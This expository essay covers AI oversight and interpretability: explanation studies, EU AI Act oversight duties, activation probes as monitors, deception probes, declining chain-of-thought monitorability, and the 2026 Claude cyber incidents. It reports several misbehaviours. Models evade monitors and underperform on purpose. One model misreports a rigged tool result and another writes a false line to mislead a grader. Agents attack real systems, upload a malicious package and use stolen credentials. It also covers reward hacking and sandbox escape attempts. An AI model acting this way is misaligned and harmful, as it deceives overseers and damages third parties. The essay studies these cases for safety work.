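Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking a system's answer against the benefit of being right, rather than simply trusting any system that seems confident. If reading an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, they have little reason to use it.

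They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to pick the right exit from a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right in 80% of the mazes. Each maze had four exits, so someone guessing at random would agree with a wrong suggestion only a quarter of the time. In some conditions, the explanation highlighted the AI's path to its suggested exit, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

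The highlighted path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, but not clearly in small or medium ones. In the largest mazes, finding the exit alone took a lot of effort, and checking the highlighted path for walls was much easier. When people got the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), they relied on wrong suggestions about as much as with no explanation.

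Making the error more obvious helped further. In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw this version, with about three wrong suggestions each, so the true overreliance rate may not be zero. If it were 5%, there would still be no failures in 45 independent decisions about one time in ten. In another study, people relied less on wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned them $0.50 than when it earned $0.01.

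These studies are good evidence that overreliance isn't inevitable, but their explanations were ideal. A wrong answer always came with a visible flaw, and the explanations let people check the answer without understanding how the system had reached it. An attribution for the loan model has neither advantage, since "rent was the main reason" could accompany a good refusal or a bad one. The suggestions in these studies also didn't come from a neural network, so the explanations couldn't be faithful or unfaithful to one.

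Forcing people to think is a less promising alternative. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that used measures such as making people wait before they saw the explanation. People accepted less wrong advice, but also less right advice. In the loan example, cutting acceptance of wrong advice by 20 points would have no benefit if acceptance of right advice fell by 3.5 points.

### Language models and expert users

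The 420 papers in *AutoAnalysis* show that experiments with language models are no longer rare, but few of these experiments show whether people can oversee the AI. Of 451 experiments that compared people with and without AI, only 54 also measured how well the AI did alone. Without that measurement, readers can't tell whether people corrected the AI's errors or just benefited from copying it.

There is much less evidence about experts who use white-box tools. The experiments on apartments, reviews, X-rays and mazes tested members of the public or clinicians, so they don't show how well an engineer would check a language model with an SAE or an activation verbalizer. People did use such tools in the blind audit by Marks and colleagues, but only four teams took part. The larger comparisons used automated investigators, which may behave differently from people.

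Expert users usually have more time for each case than a doctor with a heatmap, and are better able to test an explanation because they can change the prompt or edit the activations. But their tools produce many false statements, so checking one explanation can take hours.

A suitable experiment would give three groups of engineers the same transcripts, some containing errors that the researchers have already confirmed, and the same amount of time to review them. The first group would get only the transcripts, the second would also get descriptions of the model's activations on them, and the third would instead get descriptions of activations from unrelated transcripts. If the second group caught more errors than the first without raising more false alarms, and the third group did not, this would show that the descriptions helped because of the information they contained about the model.

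### What EU law asks of human overseers

The EU's AI Act (2024) relies on human oversight for systems that it classes as high-risk, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it isn't working properly
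- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly, using any interpretation tools that are available
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

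Article 14 addresses the right problem, but the experiments give reason to doubt that an overseer with all these abilities will catch errors. People who saw the two-feature apartment model understood it best, yet seeing its weights made them less likely to correct a serious mistake. Participants in these experiments could reject the advice, but many still accepted it when it was wrong. General awareness of automation bias may not help much either, since the warning that worked in the apartment experiment told people what was unusual about the specific case.

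The article sets no minimum for the share of errors that overseers must catch. It doesn't require an explanation for each decision, so a bank could satisfy it in other ways. To test whether its oversight is effective, a bank could mix cases with known wrong recommendations into the officers' normal work and measure how many they overturn. If the officers accept 80% of the wrong recommendations, giving them training and an override button has not made the oversight effective.

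### When an explanation is useful for checking

Mistakes were easier to recognise in the mazes than in the X-rays. Anyone can see that a path goes through a wall, but a highlighted bone looks wrong only to someone who can work out what the model was using it for. An explanation helps people check advice if it looks different when the advice is wrong, and if they can recognise the difference with much less effort than deciding the case alone would take. They also need a reason to make that effort. Without these conditions, an explanation mostly gives people another reason to agree with the advice.

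The apartment experiments also suggest that officers should record their own view of an application before they look at the model, and that the bank should flag applications unlike those in the training data. Either measure could slow the officers down, so the bank would have to check that they still accept good advice.

A list of the figures that the loan model read from the form would meet these conditions for one kind of error, misread figures. If the model has read a monthly rent of £900 as £9,000, an officer can spot the mistake in seconds. Suppose such misreadings cause 5 of the 15 wrong recommendations. Officers who used to reject 40% of wrong recommendations would now reject all five of these and four of the other ten. If they accept as many right recommendations as before, they would make 89.75 correct decisions out of 100, up from 86.75.

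The list would not help with refusals caused by postcodes, because every figure on it would be correct. To catch these, the bank could rerun each application with an otherwise similar employer in a different district and show the officer both results. If a refusal turned into an approval, the officer would know to review the file again, even without understanding the 12 district units.

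## Monitoring a system in use through its internal signals

Nobody can read the millions of conversations that people have with a popular language model, so developers rely on monitors, which are automatic checks that flag activity for review. A second language model could read everything, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that this can double the cost if the second model is as capable as the first. A probe on the first model's activations costs far less, because the model computes those activations anyway.

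### Turning a probe into a monitor

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to detect conversations in which a model's output could lead to significant harm, such as those about medical treatment. They built their monitor in five steps:

1. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write messages about high-stakes and low-stakes situations. They discarded messages with unclear labels and messages in which single words such as "trivial" gave the label away.
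2. They trained a probe on activations from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B. The version they preferred learned how much weight to give each token.
3. They set a threshold for the probe's score. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more high-stakes conversations.
4. They tested the probe on six other datasets, which included medical conversations and requests to use software tools.
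5. They sent the conversations that the probe was least sure about to a language model for a second opinion.

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language-model monitor detected 55%. The probe used about a million times less computation than language models that performed similarly overall.

"Overall" here refers to the AUROC, which measures how well a monitor ranks high-stakes conversations above low-stakes ones. The probe's average AUROC was above 0.95 on the development data. But the AUROC covers every threshold, including ones that flag far more conversations than anyone could review, so the detection rate at a low false-alarm rate is a better guide to how useful a monitor would be.

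GPT-4o also labelled the test data, and the researchers again discarded the unclear cases. They checked some of the labels by hand and found them highly consistent with their own. Real traffic contains plenty of unclear cases, so the probe would probably do worse there than on the test data. Adding just 32 labelled examples from the intended setting to the training set improved the probe, and with more examples it beat the best language model that had only been given a prompt.

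### The base-rate problem

Whether a 1% false-alarm rate is low enough depends on how rare harmful exchanges are. Suppose a system handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor detects 90% of those. It would flag 90 harmful exchanges and about 10,000 harmless ones, so its precision, the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful, would be about 0.9%.

| False-alarm rate | Harmful exchanges flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Precision |
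|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

If *h* is the share of exchanges that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

precision = *hd* / [*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*]

When *h* is tiny, precision depends mostly on *f*. A perfect detection rate would raise the 0.9% only to 1.0%.

Test results can hide this problem because researchers often use equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, as McKenzie and colleagues did. On such a test, a monitor that detects 90% of harmful examples and flags 1% of harmless ones has a precision of 99%. A false-alarm rate as low as 0.01% is also hard to demonstrate. To be 95% confident of it, a developer would need to run the monitor on about 30,000 harmless exchanges that resemble real traffic without a single false alarm.

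A precision of 0.9% would be unacceptable if the monitor blocked every exchange it flagged, because it would block 111 harmless exchanges for each harmful one. It may be acceptable if a flag only triggers a second check. A language model would then have to read 10,089 exchanges instead of a million. If it passes on 95% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones, a person gets about 186 cases, of which 46% are harmful. That 1% is optimistic, though, because harmless exchanges that the probe flagged are likely to be harder to classify than average. If the language model passes on 10% of the harmless ones, precision falls to 8%. The second check also can't recover the ten harmful exchanges that the probe missed.

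McKenzie and colleagues instead sent the conversations with scores closest to the median to a language model for the second check, then averaged the two monitors' scores. This did better than either monitor alone for the same amount of computation. But the rule makes sense only because half of their test conversations were high-stakes. In real traffic, the median conversation is harmless, so the rule would send the language model cases that nobody doubts. A deployed system should instead send the conversations with scores closest to its decision threshold.

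False alarms also add up over long tasks. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes a probe meant to detect when an AI agent is about to leak information. At a nominal flag rate of 5% per call, 59% of episodes had at least one flag. The figure would have been about 69% if flags were independent, but they tended to cluster in the same episodes. A developer who plans to halt an agent at the first flag therefore has to set the threshold based on the share of episodes it would interrupt.

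### Production probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is difficult because people who defend computer systems ask similar questions for good reasons. The researchers trained most of their probes only on short prompts and tested them on several other kinds, including prompts with hundreds of thousands of tokens of code.

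Each threshold was chosen to minimise a weighted average of error rates. A false alarm on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a legitimate security question 2. These weights reflect the base-rate problem, because almost all real prompts are ordinary.

The table shows some of the error rates. A language model produced the disguised attacks by rewriting direct requests as stories.

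| Monitor | Ordinary prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Probe, learned weight for each token | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Probe, highest ten-token average | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Probe, highest single tokens | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 38.5% |
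| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

The simplest probe missed almost every attack in a long prompt because it averages over all the tokens. Suppose 50 tokens of a request score +6 each and 900,000 tokens of harmless code score −1 each. The average is −0.9996, so the probe classifies the prompt as harmless. The highest average over any ten consecutive tokens is still +6. However, taking a maximum can cause false alarms, because a long prompt has more harmless tokens that could score high. One probe that used the highest-scoring individual tokens flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The researchers selected the ten-token version for further experiments.

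Another option is to train the probe on long prompts. A probe trained this way missed only 1.3% of long attacks, but the training cost 22 times as much.

The selected probe's overall error was comparable to that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The errors look so close partly because of the weighting, as Flash missed half as many disguised attacks. Neither would be precise enough to act on its own at a rate of 100 short attacks per million prompts. Each would flag about 91 of the attacks, but the probe would also flag about 7,000 ordinary prompts and Flash about 3,000.

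Combining the probe with the language model gave the best results. The system uses the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high, and sends the rest of the prompts to the language model. When it sent 8% of prompts to Flash, its weighted error was lower than that of either monitor alone, though the uncertainty ranges are wide and overlap. This work informed the misuse probes that Google DeepMind has since deployed in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that the main weakness of their techniques is that they do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

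### Probes for deception

A misuse monitor looks for harmful requests from users. Many safety researchers also want a monitor that detects when the model itself is deceiving people. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published one of the better-known attempts, which used probes. Other researchers have since examined how reliable such probes are.

A common way to detect deception is to give a model two contrasting instructions, such as to answer truthfully and to lie, and train a probe to distinguish the resulting activations. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that such probes sometimes flag honest responses and react to irrelevant patterns. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance. Their best single probe for all types of deception improved the AUROC by 0.032, compared with 0.108 when they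 chose a suitable probe for each type.

The larger gain came from choosing the probes after seeing the results, so it is an upper limit. Experiments on synthetic data suggested that developers could achieve this gain if they knew the type of deception in advance. Developers who don't know the type could run several probes at once, but the false alarms would add up. Ten probes with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% each could together flag up to 1% of harmless exchanges.

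Changes in style can also make a deception probe fail. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Reported AUROCs exceed 0.96 on clean benchmarks, but Kumar found the probes very fragile when the inputs differed from the training data. Both results concern how well probes match the labels in a dataset, not whether those labels are right.

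### Why deception is hard to label

An expert can usually tell from the text whether a prompt asks for help with an attack. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that deception is different because the label depends on what the model believes and intends. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to make someone believe something false to achieve a goal. They found three problems with existing test cases.

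First, a false statement may be a reflex. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice. The model may have learned only to respond to the name, without aiming to make Alice believe anything. Researchers can test this by changing the situation and checking whether the behaviour changes too. If the model still gives the wrong answer after Alice says she knows the right one, a reflex is the more likely explanation.

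The second problem is that a model that lies in a test may be playing the part the prompt describes. In one test from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a guard who has to tell the US president whether secret documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false answer, but it also wrote stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. When the researchers asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher, which it seldom did for prompts from real applications. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used a similar scenario, in which the model plays a trading bot that can trade on inside information and then lie to its boss about it. It is unclear whether a model that lies there is trying to deceive anyone.

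Third, a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and Gemini kept giving that identity under ordinary questioning. If Gemini had come to believe the claim, its answers were false but honest.

Suppose a test set contains 100 transcripts labelled as deceptive, and a probe flags 90 of them. If only 40 show strategic deception and the rest are roleplay or reflexes, the probe's detection rate for strategic deception could be anywhere from 75% to 100%, depending on how many of the ten misses are among those 40. If only ten transcripts show strategic deception, the rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Mislabelled transcripts can also make a good probe look bad, since a probe that flagged only the 40 strategic cases would score 40%.

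Smith and colleagues considered several ways around this. Researchers could look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intent, but they would still have to establish what it believes and decide how to treat fiction. They could use cases in which the model's chain of thought includes an explicit intention to deceive. These cases are usually easy to label, but they would favour the kind of lie detector that Google DeepMind's team warned about, which responds only to explicit admissions and misses unstated deception, where monitoring internal signals is most needed. Researchers could also train a model to deceive, but they would still need evidence about whether it was acting on a belief or a reflex.

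A deception probe can still be useful without perfect labels, for example to pick out transcripts for a person to read. But its accuracy on roleplay is not a sound estimate of how often it would catch a model that was seriously trying to deceive its developers.

### The decline in chain-of-thought monitorability

A chain of thought can leave out what determined an answer, as the experiments with hints showed, but it has been one of the most useful things for a monitor to read. In 2026, several developers reported that chains of thought were becoming less reliable for monitoring.

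OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers pushed the model to evade their monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The researchers found no evidence of hidden codes in its reasoning, and they stress that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which they told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI concluded that it needs auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

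Anthropic's reports are milder. In June, it described the reasoning text of Claude Mythos 5 as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. The *System Card* (2026) for the successor, Mythos 5.1, ranks the new model among the most capable Anthropic has tested at controlling its written reasoning and completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

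Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, report that a third company, Google DeepMind, also found its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than past models, although the model's reasoning remained legible and informative. They compared the three companies' disclosures and found that none covers all five indicators they consider necessary, so outsiders can't yet compare how much monitorability has declined at each company.

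Part of the change may come from models doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. According to press reports, Astra uses a looped transformer, a design that lets a model do more computation before it writes each token. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

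Lower monitorability also makes a monitor's other results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose Sol misbehaves in 100 tasks and a monitor catches 80 of them. If Astra gets 40 flags, it could have misbehaved in 50 tasks at the same detection rate, or in 100 at half that rate. OpenAI's other tests also suggest that Astra is better behaved, but if the monitor relied partly on the chain of thought, the number of flags alone doesn't show whether Astra misbehaved less or was caught less often.

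The computing power that monitoring requires is another reason for developers to want internal signals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitoring system for Astra's internal use that alerts people who can stop the model's work. The company has extended similar monitoring to all external use in which Astra operates tools, which it says takes significant computing power. A probe that filtered this traffic first could considerably reduce the computing power needed.

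There is some evidence that activations can reveal what a text monitor misses. In the experiments on leaks by agents, the probe on Qwen3-32B caught more leaking calls than a trained text classifier that read the latest message, when both flagged calls at the same rate. The probe also caught far more than a language model with no special training for the task. But these results come from one open model and one kind of misbehaviour. Training a model against a monitor can also make the monitor unreliable, as *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) notes of monitors that read the chain of thought.

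The decline also makes it harder to build the probes that might compensate for it. Researchers can currently label some transcripts as deceptive because the chain of thought contains an explicit intention to deceive. As such statements become rarer, researchers will have fewer clear examples for training and testing deception probes.

Davies and Bearman propose measuring how much better a monitor performs when it can read the chain of thought as well as the model's actions. Developers could measure the benefit of a probe in the same way. Suppose reviewers can handle 1,000 flags a day, and a text monitor that uses all of them finds 60 of 100 planted cases of misbehaviour. If giving half of the flags to a probe raises the total to 75, the activations contain information that the text monitor was missing. If the total stays at 60, the probe hasn't improved detection, though it might still be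 worth using because it costs less to run.

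## Using interpretability evidence in release decisions and incident investigations

A flag from a monitor concerns one exchange, but a developer has to judge the model itself when deciding whether to release it or explaining why it attacked a stranger's computer. Developers publish part of their reasoning in system cards, documents released with a new model that describe its testing and known faults. The most detailed public cases using a model's activations come from Anthropic.

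### Test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In 2025, Anthropic needed to know whether Sonnet 4.5's 0% rate of misaligned behaviour depended on the model recognising its tests. Suppressing that recognition with a simple subtraction raised the rate to about 8%. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda pointed out that this made the tests usable again. He contrasted the method with the field's earlier attempts at near-complete reverse-engineering, which he dismissed as useless.

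The only check was the steered model's behaviour, which the subtraction may have disturbed in other ways. Anthropic still released Sonnet 4.5, but the finding gave it a reason not to take the 0% at face value.

Models can behave worse when they recognise a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models with high rates of "metagaming", roughly reasoning about the test instead of the task, respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Knowing that a model was suspicious therefore isn't enough for a developer to correct its test score. Suppressing the suspicion, as Anthropic did, at least gives an estimate of whether the suspicion raised or lowered the score.

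### Two faults in Claude Opus 4.6

Early checkpoints of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language, and nobody knew why. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated with natural language autoencoders. In one transcript, the only obvious cue for Russian was the user's mention of vodka, but the autoencoders' explanations described the user as someone whose first language was really Russian before that word appeared. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

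They then counted references to languages in the explanations for five transcripts in which the model switched to a different language. References to the language of the eventual reply appeared well before the model used it, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. This made it unlikely that the explanations were random confabulation.

The pattern suggested that some prompts in the training data had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language, such as Russian. A model trained on such pairs learns to infer a person's "real" language from faint traces. The researchers searched the data and found examples. This search was a much better check on the explanations than reading the activations again, because the examples exist whether or not the explanations were accurate. To prove that the examples caused the switching, Anthropic would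 have to retrain the model without them and see whether it stopped. Even without that experiment, the audit gave Anthropic a specific defect to fix.

The second fault looked more like dishonesty. A user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately.

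Whether the model planned to mislead the user matters for a release decision. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive.

Investigators checked the account with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributed to an output. A feature for "ends in 91" was active while the model read the problem, and it contributed more than a feature for "ends in 92" that was active on the tool's result. This supports the claim that the model's precomputed answer overrode the tool's result. Suppressing the "ends in 91" feature and checking whether the model then reported 492 would test this claim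 more directly. The claim that the model had no plan to deceive is weaker, because it rests on explanations that didn't mention deception but can easily omit things. Even if that claim is right, the model failed to tell the user that the two answers conflicted, and Anthropic needed to fix that.

### Reasoning about a grader in Claude Mythos Preview

During training, Mythos Preview received a programming task with an instruction not to use macros, which are shortcuts that expand into longer code. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the explanations of its activations described the line as a way to mislead a grader. The model wrote none of this in its output.

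Anyone who read the script could see that the line was false. The explanations added a motive, for which the evidence is weaker. The closest experimental support comes from Opus 4.6, which gave even numbers when its instructions rewarded them, without mentioning the reward. That shows that a related model can respond to a grader without saying so, but not why Mythos Preview wrote this line. Researchers could rerun the task with a note that only a person will read the script, and then with a note that nobody will check for macros. If the line appeared equally often, habit would be a better explanation than deceit.

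ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* reports that Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training in February 2026 after seeing signs of reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task). In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found reward hacking, broken tasks or configuration errors in more than 10% of the environments in use. The article doesn't connect either decision to evidence from activations, so neither should be credited to interpretability.

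### The newest system cards

Anthropic reports in the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, cites this as a reason to monitor activations directly. The chain of thought will show less of how such a model reaches its answers.

OpenAI's cards for GPT-6.2 describe behavioural tests that measure, for example, whether an agent gets around an explicit refusal, conceals an obstacle from the user or carries out unauthorised requests from other agents. OpenAI combines fixed tests like these with observations from training and production, and with AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. Behavioural tests are the right choice when the behaviour itself is the fault, since an agent that attacks a system outside its task has failed regardless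 of what its activations contain. They are less useful for finding out whether a model that behaves well in testing would also behave well elsewhere.

Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon is also harder to monitor than earlier models, so all three companies increasingly need evidence from model internals, though needing it more doesn't make it more reliable.

### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. Each model had instructions that named a fictional target and said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Claude often wrote that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic concluded that this belief had led the models to attack real targets.

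Anthropic revised that conclusion in September, in a longer assessment that also disclosed a fourth incident. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. By then the original conclusion had spread. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that a critic had criticized the company for a letter to Congress that blamed the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. The company later walked back the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that it could have handled the matter better.

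The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. The investigators wanted to know whether the model had really believed this was a simulation.

In the first test, fresh copies of the model saw each piece of evidence from the transcript without the rest of the transcript. They judged that 79% of the evidence came from real systems. In the incident itself, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps. The model could recognise signs that the systems were real, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain why it dismissed them.

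The investigators then went back to the point where the model was about to commit to the upload, edited the evidence in its context, and ran it from there many times.

| Evidence added | Runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real | Runs with actions outside the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 11% | about 45% |
| Signs of a simulation | almost none | about 45% |
| Signs of the real internet | 88% | about 45% |

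This applies the logic of activation patching to a transcript. If the belief that the target was simulated had been driving the attack, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks, but it didn't. The model stopped uploading the package by its original route only when it was told explicitly that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs. The model apparently needed near-certainty before it would stop, which supports Anthropic's description of its behaviour as reckless.

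The evidence from activations was much weaker. The investigators used natural language autoencoders and the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word in a body of text. Anthropic concluded that these tools "weakly suggested" that Mythos 5's statements were sometimes inconsistent with, or more confident than, its internal state. The tools also weakly suggested that an internal research model involved in another of the incidents had rationalised evidence to continue.

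Anthropic treats agreement between the two tools as meaningful evidence that a concept was encoded in the activations. But a model that keeps writing "this is a simulation" probably has to represent the alternative too, so finding "real" in its activations doesn't show that it believed the target was real. A good control would be a transcript from a genuine simulation in which the model discussed the same question. If the tools detected "real" just as often there, the finding would be weak evidence of what Mythos 5 believed during the attack.

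Anthropic says that it trusts the chain of thought and the model's answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That ranking is hard to accept for this incident, because the chain of thought had supported the conclusion that Anthropic later revised, and the model's answers contradicted one another. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the investigators said that operators wouldn't read them, compared with 13% otherwise. Consistent answers wouldn't have settled the question either. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that in the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 attacked a real organisation and maintained in every later answer that the machine was part of the exercise. The edited transcripts are better evidence because they don't depend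 on the model being honest or understanding itself.

Interpretability also played no visible part in finding the incidents. Anthropic found them by searching transcripts, about 141,000 at first and eventually 481 million. Its new chain-of-thought monitors would have caught the other main incidents but missed the one with Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real. That reasoning might have affected a probe less, but finding out would require running one on these transcripts.

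The investigators also looked for a root cause in the training data but didn't find a definitive one. Biased reasoning occurred during training but didn't become more common as training went on. In a different experiment, described by ITmedia, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that allowed reward hacking. In simulations, the model then tried to escape its sandbox, attack other companies' infrastructure and change its own reward. It had not shown comparable behaviour before this training. Training that allows reward hacking is therefore a possible cause of such attacks, but the experiment doesn't show that it caused these four.

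### Who can check the evidence

Outsiders can check some of these claims without the model's weights. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can judge how obvious the signs were that the internet was real. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code, along with autoencoders for open models, so other researchers can test the method. But nobody outside Anthropic can reproduce the tools' findings about Mythos 5, or search the training data that explained the Russian replies.

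ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had already published a review of an incident at OpenAI. Anthropic then signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four of its own incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. This should let METR find out whether the published excerpts are typical. To check the interpretability results, METR would also need the tools' output on activations it had chosen.

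A reviewer may see evidence that the public can't, and readers then have to trust the reviewer as well as the developer. After METR assessed how fast Anthropic's capabilities were growing, the company withheld most of the underlying material as commercially sensitive, according to *Anthropic отложила обучение своей следующей ИИ-модели* (2026).

More reviewers may soon work inside the companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to embedding outside evaluators, and Mowshowitz writes in *AI #197* that OpenAI is allowing at least some form of this. Mathur writes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei wants a law requiring companies to give such evaluators access like an employee's.

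A developer could allow a fair test without sharing its weights. The reviewer would choose the transcripts and tokens, include controls from ordinary conversations and genuine simulations, and write down in advance what result would count against the developer's account. The developer would run the tools and return every output. If explanations of the Mythos 5 transcript mentioned a real target in 30 of 50 cases and explanations of the controls did so in 28 of 50, the reviewer could reject the finding without access to the weights. The reviewer would need some assurance that the outputs were genuine, which is one reason to have an evaluator on site.

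### How much weight the evidence can bear

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wanted the equivalent of a brain scan for AI models that would probably reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power. Developers would scan a model, try to fix the problems they found and scan it again. He said Anthropic was aiming for interpretability to detect most problems reliably by 2027, and he expected such scans to become part of how companies test their most capable models before release.

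Nanda replied to hopes of this kind the same year in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He argued that current tools leave part of a model's computation unexplained, that researchers usually have no correct answer to check them against, and that failing to find deception can't show that there is none. He thought black-box methods were unreliable too. He concluded that developers should use interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards and stop expecting near-certainty from it.

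Both men think the work is worth doing, but they disagree about whether high reliability is a realistic goal. The cases so far support Nanda's position. In the strongest one, the Russian replies, investigators got a hypothesis from the tool, but most of their confidence in it came from the training data. In the Mythos 5 investigation, the tools added a weak hint to a conclusion based on edited transcripts. None of these cases shows that the tools could find most of a model's problems. Better tools remain possible, but developers have to make release decisions with the ones they have.

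In the update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. It now puts more effort into research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team turned to practical tasks a year earlier.

Lindsey argues that developers need interpretability to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and use, and predict how training will affect a model. Lindsey adds that written reasoning may reveal less as models do more of their thinking internally, and that the incidents have created a need for investigators who can work out why a model acted and explain it to the public. Lindsey points to the assessment of the four incidents and to another of a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*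 (2026) reports that Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access in that test and used it to take unauthorised actions.

The team has changed its priorities but is continuing basic research on how models think and generalise, so the change is not an admission that full understanding is impossible. The reasons for the change are mostly about demand. An investigation may well depend on what a model was "thinking", as Lindsey argues, but the Mythos 5 assessment shows that the available tools can leave that question largely unanswered.

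### What a release argument may claim

Suppose the bank's auditor finds signs that the language model for covering letters favours members of golf clubs. The prior chance of such a preference was 10%, and the tool detects 58% of real preferences but also raises the alarm on 30% of clean models. The chance that this model has the preference is then

0.10 × 0.58 / (0.10 × 0.58 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 18%

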